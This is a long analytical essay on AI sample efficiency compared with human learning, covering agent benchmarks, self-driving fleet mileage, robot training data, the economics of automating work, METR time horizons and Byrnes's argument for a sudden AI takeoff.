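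The exam tests such agents on 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five levels, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next, where it can use what it learned earlier about the tools, the files or the client's preferences. With a second try at each level after detailed feedback, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the levels and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. Across 17 systems, the second try raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

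These totals do not measure how much the agents learned. A system that passed each level it reached 75 per cent of the time, whatever it had done before, would finish 24 per cent of the tasks and clear 46 per cent of the levels, almost exactly what Opus 5 did. Opus 5 therefore seems not to have improved along the way, unless the later levels are harder, in which case it must have learned something to keep passing them at the same rate.

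In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026) measured improvement more directly. Their agent watched up to 48 videos about chess openings, about 15 hours in total. It wrote questions about each video, kept those that the model could not answer unaided, and revised a set of notes until the model could answer more of them. The model's weights did not change. The researchers then tested the agent on 110 multiple-choice questions based on 24 other videos about the same openings.

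Gemini 3 Flash answered 48 per cent of questions correctly without notes, 55 per cent with notes from 12 videos, and 72 per cent with notes from all 48. GPT-5.2 had written the notes, so one model benefited from what another had learned. Searching the transcripts of the same videos raised the score only to 49 per cent. In a second test, on new features of the image editor Photoshop, notes from 16 videos raised a newer Gemini model's score from 21 to 50 per cent.

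The notes also helped a little in play. GPT-5.2 with notes played GPT-5.2 without them, and a chess program judged the positions. The player with notes had the better position in 69 per cent of games after three moves and 62.5 per cent after five.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the agent with people on a very small scale, by answering the test questions themselves after watching 12, 24, 36 and 48 videos. They do not say how many people took part, and they warn that the result is not statistically representative. The people scored higher than the agent and often needed only one good video to understand an opening. But they had built the test, and if they answered the same questions in all four sessions, some of their improvement may have come from repetition. A convincing comparison would need a larger group of people who had never seen the questions.

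## Learning to drive a car and control a robot

A teenager can learn to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have covered billions of miles. But the teenager knows a lot about objects, distances and other people before her first lesson. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel counts her 16 years of experience as training data and still concludes that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

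### The hours behind the comparison

A sixteen-year-old who was awake for 15.5 hours a day has had

16 × 365 × 15.5 ≈ 90,000

waking hours, and a few dozen driving lessons hardly change that total. Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers, publishes its mileage. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives while the owner watches the road. Its total reached 18.0 billion miles in late November 2026, including 7.17 billion in cities, according to the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*.

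At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, the two fleets compare with the teenager as follows:

| | Miles | Hours | Multiple of 90,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no driver | 271.3 million | 10.9 million | 120 |
| Tesla, supervised | 18.0 billion | 720 million | 8,000 |

Teslas probably travel faster outside cities. If they average 60 miles an hour there, Tesla's multiple falls to about 5,200. Patel's estimate therefore fits Tesla but is at least eight times too high for Waymo's driverless miles.

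*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* notes that Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. The simulator, a world model derived from Google DeepMind's Genie 3, generates what the car's cameras and laser sensors would detect. Byrnes would count these simulated miles, as he counts AlphaZero's games against itself. Two billion of them would bring Waymo's multiple to about 1,000, the bottom of Patel's range.

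### Miles driven and miles needed

These totals mostly measure how much people use the cars. Tesla's counter adds up the mileage that each car reports when it parks, not the video that engineers select for training, and it includes miles driven with old versions of the software. Yearly figures in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) add up to about 760 million miles by the end of 2023. The same calculation would then have given a multiple of 340 instead of 8,000, but the number of miles needed to learn to drive did not grow 24-fold in three years.

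Waymo's researchers had published a comparison of its cars with human drivers by the time the cars had covered 7.1 million driverless miles, which took about three times the teenager's waking hours. That total doesn't show how much driving the cars needed in order to learn either, because they could already drive alone when the count began, and it leaves out earlier tests with a person ready to take over. To find how much they needed, a company would have to train the same system on smaller and smaller shares of its data and test each version.

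Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has estimated that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of training data, because rare situations have to be learned from experience. He had earlier suggested 6 billion, according to the car news site Electrek. Tesla passed both figures, but in October 2026 it was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Another billion miles of ordinary commuting may teach the system very little.

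Rare situations make a better comparison than total hours. Suppose a sofa falls off a lorry in front of a car once in every million miles. Tesla's fleet would have encountered 18,000 of them. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 50 years has about a 60 per cent chance of never encountering one, yet most drivers would know to brake or steer around it the first time, because they have learned outside driving that sofas are solid and that falling things bounce. A learning algorithm that could apply such knowledge on the road would not need thousands of recorded examples.

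### A different standard of safety

A newly qualified teenager is a poor driver by the standard people apply to driverless cars. Waymo reports that its cars have 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, about 95 per cent fewer than the 0.21 for the average human driver in the areas where it operates. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used public crash reports, so other researchers can repeat it.

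Proving that a car is safe also takes many more miles than a driving test. If a fleet has no crashes of this kind in *m* million miles, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*m* per million. To show that the rate is below 0.21, the fleet must therefore drive

3 / 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles

without one. That is over six times the teenager's waking hours. Even a car that learned as fast as she did would have to drive this far before its maker could demonstrate its safety on the road.

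Tesla's figures are harder to interpret. In October 2026, Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reported one major collision per 6.0 million miles driven by the software under human supervision, compared with Tesla's own estimate of one per 0.66 million miles for American drivers. But Teslas that people drove themselves, with emergency braking and warnings switched on, went 2.0 million miles between major collisions. Compared with those cars, the supervised software's advantage is threefold instead of ninefold, and the software and an attentive driver achieved it together.

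Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to February 2026. Electrek estimates that this is four times the human rate in similar conditions, though operators of driverless cars must report minor contacts that human drivers often don't. By late November, Tesla had counted about 6 million miles with no safety monitor in the car. On 2 December, the company announced a total of 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving.

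Tesla's supervised fleet has driven 66 times as far as Waymo's cars have without drivers, but there is much stronger evidence that Waymo's cars can drive safely without human supervision. Differences in sensors, maps and choice of streets may explain this, so the number of miles alone is a poor measure of how well either system learns.

### The computer in the car

The essay's author thinks that small onboard computers explain much of why self-driving cars need so much data. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 GB of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each if it stored nothing else. The brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same error, so a car company has to compensate for its small network with a lot of driving data.

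The computer limits what a car can do. Musk has admitted that cars with Tesla's older Hardware 3 will never drive unsupervised. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026), he blamed a fault that gives the chip about one-eighth of its successor's effective memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data.

But a model can be trained on a larger computer than the one that runs it. A company could train an enormous network in a data centre on relatively little driving data, then train a small network to imitate it. The small network would lose some of the large one's skill, but the large one could generate as much simulated driving as the small one needed. So if known algorithms could learn to drive from little data given a large enough network, the size of the car's computer would not stop anyone from showing it.

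### An eighteen-year upbringing

Byrnes proposes a stricter test than comparing totals. Researchers would take any general learning algorithm they already know and let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds such as Minecraft, watching YouTube videos and reading books. They would then give it 30 hours of practice in real cars, with minimal instruction. The algorithm would pass if it could drive as well as a person.

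This gives the machine roughly the same opportunities as the teenager, so her childhood no longer gives her an advantage. Byrnes says no known algorithm would pass. He argues that if one could, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

The essay's author replies with a narrower claim about EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games from two hours of play. The author sees a "maybe 60%" chance that a much larger version could learn to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied real driving, perhaps with some standard techniques for getting more from the same data. That version would need more than 16,000 GB of memory, over a thousand times what Tesla's current car computer has. This is about as much as 14 of the servers that companies typically use to run a leading language model.

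Two years of driving around the clock is about 17,500 hours, which is a fifth of the teenager's waking life and a six-hundredth of Waymo's driverless hours. If the author is right, Patel's ratio reflects how companies chose to build their cars more than the limits of known algorithms. But this learner would still not pass Byrnes's test, because all 17,500 hours would be driving, nearly 600 times the 30 hours he allows. The author accepts that researchers are missing some ideas, especially about how to train a world model that stays useful in new surroundings.

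The 60 per cent is a personal estimate, and EfficientZero V2's results support it only modestly. The program learned in games and simulated control tasks, where it could fail as often as necessary. The enlarged program could not crash a real car thousands of times, so it would have to learn about crashes from recordings or in a simulator that predicts them accurately.

Byrnes had already rejected the replies that the resulting AI would be too big for a car and that training it would take more computation than anyone could afford. He offered to explain why if the disagreement depended on them. The author still considers size a major obstacle and expects human-like learning to require more computation. Teaching a smaller network would largely solve the size problem. The computation problem is harder to dismiss, since nobody has shown how much computation a successful upbringing would take.

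Byrnes's inference from the lack of such a product is reasonable. A learner that passed could probably pick up warehouse work and cooking too, so it would be worth much more than a taxi service. Companies therefore have a strong reason to build one if they know how. But their failure to build one doesn't show how different the missing algorithm must be from the ones they use now.

Tesla has adopted one small part of this upbringing. In November 2026 it began releasing a version of its driving software whose vision encoder, which turns camera images into information the rest of the network can use, had trained on millions of internet videos. The cars share this encoder with Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. In the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla credits the encoder with better "data efficiency" and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of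 critical interventions. The notes don't include a figure for how much driving data the encoder saved, so the improvement may come from better vision rather than faster learning.

### Teaching a robot by remote control

Robot developers don't have a million customers driving around with cameras every day, so they produce much of their data themselves. They often use teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The system records the camera images, the task instruction and the robot's movements. A network then learns to predict the movements from the images and the instruction. Many developers start with a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, so that it can recognise objects such as mugs before it learns to lift them.

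Patel says that a person can learn to operate any humanoid or robot arm remotely within hours, though he gives no source. If he is right, robots are limited by how they are controlled rather than by their bodies. When an operator can make a robot fold a shirt, its motors and grippers are good enough for the job.

The operator's few hours of practice are weaker evidence about how fast people learn to handle objects, because she has folded shirts for years and only has to learn how her movements correspond to the robot's. A fair comparison would use a network that already folds shirts well with one robot and measure how much practice it needs with another.

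Developers' results from 2025 suggest that general experience can replace a good deal of practice in a particular setting. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its model π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing household tasks in roughly 100 homes. These recordings made up only 2.4 per cent of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest included data from other robots, other tasks and the web. The company then had robots running the model tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The model did about as well as a version trained in those same homes, though both still made mistakes.

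Google DeepMind measured how many demonstrations its Gemini Robotics model needed to learn a new task. On seven of eight short tasks, the model succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time after at most 100 demonstrations, which took an operator between 15 minutes and an hour to record. A person might need about that much practice with an unfamiliar tool. For longer and more delicate tasks, such as folding an origami fox or packing a lunch box, the developers used 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations each, though most people could pack a lunch box after seeing it done once.

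Another company, Generalist, announced in November 2025 that it had trained a model on 270,000 hours of recorded object handling. This is only three times the teenager's waking hours, compared with 120 times for Waymo and thousands of times for Tesla. Robots may therefore be worse at their jobs than self-driving cars partly because they have been trained on less data. Patel thinks that more demonstrations will not be enough, since the industry has collected millions of hours of them and robots still cannot do complex, open-ended work. But those hours are spread over many companies and types of robot, and there may not be a single model that has learned from all of them.

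Robots score much lower on broad tests than on the developers' short tasks. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite a success rate of 12 per cent on household tasks from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. They assume a human score of 100 per cent because people do such tasks routinely, rather than basing it on a test of people under the same conditions.

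A robot can get this low score even if it does each part of a job fairly well. If it completes a short step 70 per cent of the time, it will complete six in a row only 12 per cent of the time, unless it can notice a mistake and recover. A person who drops a sock while loading a washing machine picks it up and carries on. A network has little chance to learn this kind of recovery from demonstrations that contain only smooth successes, so developers may need to record more mistakes and recoveries as well as more hours of demonstrations.

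## Automating office work without such an algorithm

A company may be able to automate office work without a model that learns as fast as a person. It can spend heavily to train a model on a common task, then use it so many times that the training cost per use is small. If such tasks make up enough of the economy, AI could transform it with today's learning algorithms, even if they need a lot of data.

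Patel accepts part of this argument, although he thinks models learn very inefficiently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines someone who must read all the public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, before she can program competently. Training her would make no sense, because she would be old before she finished and could then work on only one project at a time. But a model can train on all that code in parallel on a huge number of chips, and every copy can then program.

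### What a skill costs per use

Suppose a developer spends $10 million teaching a model to check suppliers' statements against a firm's own records. Training a clerk to do it costs $2,000, including a colleague's time, and she does it 2,000 times before she changes jobs. Her training therefore costs $1 per use. That figure stays the same however many clerks the world employs, because each of them has to learn the task. (All these figures are invented.)

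| Number of uses | Training cost per use, model | Training cost per use, people |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2,000 | $1 |
| 1 million | $10 | $1 |
| 1 billion | $0.01 | $1 |

For a million uses, training people would cost a tenth of what the developer spent. For a billion uses, employers would have to train 500,000 clerks at a cost of $1 billion, a hundred times what the developer spent.

The model may also save wages. Let *F* be the cost of training it, *N* the number of uses, *h* the human training cost per use, and *s* the wages saved per use after paying for the computation. Training the model is worthwhile if

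*F* < *N* × (*h* + *s*).

If *h* is $1 and *s* is $4, the developer recovers the $10 million after 2 million uses. For a task that comes up only 5,000 times, the developer can spend at most $25,000 without losing money.

A more sample-efficient algorithm would lower *F*. That would hardly matter for the task with a billion uses, where training already costs only a cent per use, but it could make the task with 5,000 uses worth automating. The economic case for learning from little data therefore depends mostly on how much work consists of rare tasks, or of tasks that change before a developer can recover the cost of training.

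Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example of a rare task. A biologist had to decide whether dots on microscope slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem for deep learning. One could train a network to do it, but her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, and the network would be little use for her next small chore. Patel thinks human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training programme for every such chore.

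Developers can spread some of the cost by training in stages. A general model might learn from the web, a legal software company might then train it on contracts, and a law firm might add its own templates. Each stage has fewer users than the one before but also needs less new data. Eventually, though, the model has to learn how one office or client does things, perhaps from only a few examples.

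### Tasks and whole jobs

Patel argued in December 2025 that developers cannot automate even a single job by training a fixed set of skills into a model. He reasoned that a worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge picked up at work, and that these things change from day to day. His claim is too strong as a general rule, because how far trained-in skills can go depends on the job. In his later essay, Patel mentions bank tellers and travel agents as workers whose jobs were predictable enough for older technology to automate.

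He considers software engineering one of the less predictable jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable. If AI halves the hours an engineer spends on each project, and cheaper software leads customers to order two and a half times as many projects, demand for engineers' time rises by 25 per cent. But if AI could do entire projects alone, more orders would not create more work for engineers.

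The bet is only an indirect test of how well models learn. Even if models had learned to do most of the work, Patel could win because software became very cheap, and a recession could make Patel lose. AI could also change the economy greatly while the number of engineers kept growing.

Developers' revenue has similar limits as evidence. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel notes that it has grown faster than the computing power they use, which he takes as evidence of economies of scale. Customers evidently value the trained-in skills, but they pay for what a model can do, and its price doesn't measure how much data it needed to learn.

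Patel also points out that revenue from AI is a tiny fraction of the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year. He rejects the explanation that this is because companies are slow to adopt new technology. He argues that an AI with human abilities would be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes and the company could copy one that had already worked well. This is a fair point about an AI that could replace a worker completely, but a model that does only some of a worker's tasks requires the company to reorganise the rest of the job, which takes time even if the model is very good at its part.

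### Tasks that take a week

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR later warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks.

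In November 2026, METR published results from a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. This is a tenfold increase each year, so if it continued, models would be finishing ten-week tasks by late 2027.

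An employer may need to check a model with a one-week horizon more than once a week. Suppose the week is METR's usual 50 per cent horizon, and the model is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task in any hour of a 40-hour task. It would then succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 35 minutes. Real models don't fail at such a steady rate, but for a firm that needs its invoices to be right, the horizon will always be much shorter than the 50 per cent figure.

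Horizons at work seem to be shorter still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examines what OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam corrected the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on general test scores and METR's trend were 41 and 33 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those estimates implied.

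Part of the discrepancy arises because METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and it estimates that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's and Google's figures use specialists' time, a difference of only three to four times remains. Some of that may arise because METR chose tasks that a program can check.

The difference between the programmer and the specialist is evidence about learning. A person who stays in a field may become several times faster at its tasks, whereas a model with frozen weights starts every session with the same general skill and whatever notes it has kept. METR's horizons do not measure this improvement with experience. They could keep doubling because developers train models on more and longer tasks, although a model probably has to adapt to some surprises to finish a week's work.

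### Engineering without judgement

Two case studies looked more closely at what models do when nobody can list the steps in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the main research questions of two unpublished papers, with one agent per paper. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a network such as TabPFN no longer resemble what it can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own computation, and additional money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

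The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The only technical problem they could not solve was a bug in the software that ran them, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. A trial of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

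The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their computing budget unspent.

The agents' response to criticism is the most relevant part for learning. Each agent could send drafts to a reviewing program, which identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found. The program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to start again with a better design. Office workers also need to change how they work when they are corrected.

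Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the reviews might also help improve the model. If a program could reliably recognise good research, developers could use its scores as rewards to train better judgement into the model, without needing a more human-like learner. Nobody knows whether the reviewing program can do this, because both papers were poor and it may reject everything. Two papers are also a very small sample, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have come out since.

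METR found a similar weakness in its newer tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so we would expect this pattern if progress comes mainly from training on more tasks.

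Models can still be very useful in a job they cannot do alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company's models improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to researchers. Anthropic's staff had guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

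METR's estimate is better evidence than the staff polls, but outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam also mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI without human-like learning has already made one kind of highly skilled work considerably more productive. It has not yet replaced the people who decide what to work on.

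### Can more training make up for slow learning?

Bouchard does not think any realistic amount of training can compensate for learning slowly. Assuming that AlphaStar practiced StarCraft II for 60,000 years, Bouchard estimates that it needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a professional player. If it practiced for 13,000 years instead, the ratio is still roughly 600.

For many tasks, developers cannot get the data at all. Therapists rarely record their sessions, to protect patients' privacy, and companies and governments negotiate in private. There may be no videos of a factory worker using an obscure machine. Developers can pay people to act out some of these situations, but sessions with an actor playing a patient are a poor substitute for years of treating real patients.

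Bouchard also argues that having a skill includes being able to adapt when the task changes. Some top StarCraft players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because its best opponents met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. People could likewise learn to beat an AI that negotiates contracts. Each time the task changed, the AI would need more training, and the cost of that training would be spread over fewer uses. Frequent changes would make some common tasks as expensive to automate as rare ones.

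These are good reasons to expect gaps in what trained-in skills can cover. But Bouchard's forecast of less than one chance in a thousand by the end of 2032 relies partly on weaker arguments. One is that AI cannot learn from video the way it learns from text, but Dreamer 4's success in Minecraft shows that it can still learn a good deal from video. Another is that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any science. But Kirgis and colleagues list reported improvements on mathematical problems by AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models propose programs and a computer tests them.

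Bouchard also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. This would be a serious obstacle if more computation were the only way to improve models, but METR is confident that faster growth in computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Even if each of Bouchard's obstacles is real, a forecast of one in a thousand requires near certainty that researchers will not overcome them in seven years.

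### Judging by the difficulty of the task

Evidence about current models may be a poor guide to tasks they cannot do yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points to a list of AI's abilities that the computer scientist Andrew Ng published in 2016. The list did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text, all of which language models could do by 2025.

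Erdil mainly criticises an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by about 0.7 per cent over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models could affect 20 per cent of work, and that automation would be worthwhile for 23 per cent of that, or 4.6 per cent of all work. The cost of that work would fall by about 15 per cent, equivalent to a productivity gain of 17.6 per cent. Multiplying this gain by the 4.6 per cent share gives roughly 0.8 per cent. Erdil considers this reasonable for better versions of the language models of the time, but not for AI that learns to do other kinds of work.

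He proposes starting from what the brain needs. It performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a person who has lived a billion seconds, or about thirty years, has used 10²⁴. Developers already train models with more computation than that, and for most tasks they have at least as much data as a person, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

Erdil estimates when developers might find such an algorithm by considering how much computation the search could take. Developers had probably used at most 10³⁰ operations in total by 2025, and he puts the upper limit at 10⁴⁵, based on how much useful computation evolution could have done. He spreads the probability evenly over the 15 powers of ten in between. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15, which gives a 20 per cent chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model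 and gets a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The even spread is assumed for convenience, with little evidence, and training chatbots is not the same use of computation as searching for new algorithms. But Erdil's reason for thinking 10 per cent is too low does not depend on this calculation. Developers can use a worse algorithm, compensate with more computation, and spread the cost over every copy of the model. He expects the first human-level systems to work this way. He also expects them to master scientific reasoning before physical skills, because evolution has had much less time to make people good at science. The agents' success at research engineering fits this prediction better than their poor choice of experiments does.

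Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), arguing that continual learning does not matter for the current path of AI progress and that existing models already count as AGI. A commenter on Patel's 2026 essay, very probably Lambert, since Patel addressed him as Nathan, calls the focus on human-like learning a distraction from what models do well. He suggests that human-like learning might take $100 trillion of research, while models built with existing technology will transform the economy anyway. On this view, transformative AI could come within a few years even if nobody finds a better learner. The commenter does not estimate how much work such models could take over, and the disagreement with Patel depends on this.

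In December 2025, Patel expected developers to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 without having automated all office work. He thought human-level continual learning might take five to ten years after the first versions appeared, and put AGI a decade or two away. He may no longer hold this view, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) lists him among several forecasters who moved to earlier dates after METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz gives somewhat less than even odds that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

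## A small team finds the algorithm

Even if trained-in skills cannot transform the economy, somebody may still find an algorithm that learns as people do. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects this to come from a small group working on a method that few people have heard of and that does nothing useful yet. He expects the method to go from seeming irrelevant to producing a superintelligence, an AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, within two years at most and perhaps within a single week. The rest of the world would still look much as it does today, with more chips and better language models. Byrnes knows this view is unpopular, and thinks that over 95 per cent of the people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

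His argument has four premises:

1. The human brain owes its general ability to a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has discovered.
2. Language models will never match that algorithm, whatever developers add to them.
3. The algorithm needs very little computation, perhaps one gaming chip, both to train an AI and to run it.
4. Once an AI of this kind does anything impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate it from superintelligence.

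The conclusion about speed depends on premise 4, because someone could accept the other three and still expect a decade of steady improvement on cheap computers. If premise 4 is true but the algorithm needs an enormous data centre, the jump would be just as sudden, but only a few companies could make it. Premise 3 mainly affects who could build such an AI and whether governments would notice. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups would be able to train one.

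Premise 2 matters because language models might otherwise get there first. Byrnes defends it only briefly, mainly by arguing that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but offers no clear way past what people already know. When a person hears something she doesn't understand, she asks what it means, whereas a language model learns to say the same thing in the same context. He adds that children who grow up without a grammatical language will create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

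A commenter on the post pointed out that reinforcement learning weakens this argument, because a program can reward a correct answer that no person has found. Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that we would find out quite soon whether he was right. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people, and models have reportedly finished tasks that take a person a week. They still don't meet his test of building a billion-dollar company unaided, but the claim that they never will is harder to defend than it was.

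### A few insights or many tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this disagreement in 2008 on the group blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could make an AI enormously more capable in a short time. Hanson expected AI to improve through the slow accumulation of many tools and much knowledge about particular things. If Hanson is right, a small team cannot get far ahead of everyone else, because one insight gives it only a small part of what it needs.

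The jump that Yudkowsky expected is nicknamed "foom". The critical essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* defines it as going from one person's ability to that of human civilisation within days or hours.

Language models provide some support for both sides. One commenter on Byrnes's post says a 30-page guide could explain the core of how they work, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But the models also needed trillions of tokens of training data and many years of improvements, as Hanson would have expected.

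Byrnes can accept that an AI needs a lot of content because he expects his learner to collect it without help. He imagines a superintelligence whose training included nothing about cryptocurrency. It could not answer a question about the subject at first, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject better than any expert. He applies the same reasoning to jobs. He thinks nobody will need to do research to adapt AI to each new industry, just as nobody has to redesign the human brain before someone takes up industrial design. Many people instead expect AI systems to do that research.

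He differs from Yudkowsky about the cause of the jump. Yudkowsky emphasised AI that improves its own design, whereas Byrnes thinks such self-improvement would only shorten a takeoff that was already short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance,

where optimisation power is the effort put into improving the AI and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. Forecasters who expect language models to take off quickly usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising but that automated researchers will make the effort rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once somebody has the right algorithm, so a few people could make rapid progress.

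### How much computation does a brain use?

Byrnes bases premise 3 mostly on the brain. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he takes the brain's computation as an upper limit on what an equally capable AI would need. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, each of which passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. If a computer needs one arithmetic operation to do the work of one such signal, the brain is equivalent to

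10¹⁴ × (0.1 to 1) × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report Byrnes used as his starting point, allowed for up to ten times as many synapses and up to 100 operations per signal, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷. Byrnes prefers one operation per signal because some of what synapses do seems to amount to simple logic, such as checking whether two signals arrive together.

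Byrnes also thinks a good program would need far fewer operations than the brain. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. His earlier post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) describes a circuit of some 30 neurons that keeps a wave of activity going round in a loop. A programmer could replace the whole circuit with one line of code for a sine wave. Byrnes guesses that such savings might cut the total by a factor of 100, but he says he is not justifying the number.

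The comparison also assumes that a gaming chip can use all its speed on brain-like work. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that brain signals are sparse, meaning only a few connections are active at any moment. These chips are fastest when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, so they might achieve only a fraction of their rated speed on sparse signals.

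Memory is a bigger difficulty. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 GB of information. Someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would reach roughly that total:

100 × 25 × 365 × 86,400 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁰ bits ≈ 9.9 GB.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of its own memory, so an AI that had to keep 100 GB ready for use would not fit there. Byrnes still estimated a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC with this chip would be enough to run human-level AI at human speed.

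### Training on a gaming chip

If a chip runs an AI at human speed, training the AI through a human upbringing will take about as long as raising a person. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ operations a second comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, which would take an RTX 4090 about 24 years. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives a lower figure, a thousandth of the computation that went into training language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth of that would be 2 × 10²², or nearly eight years on the same chip.

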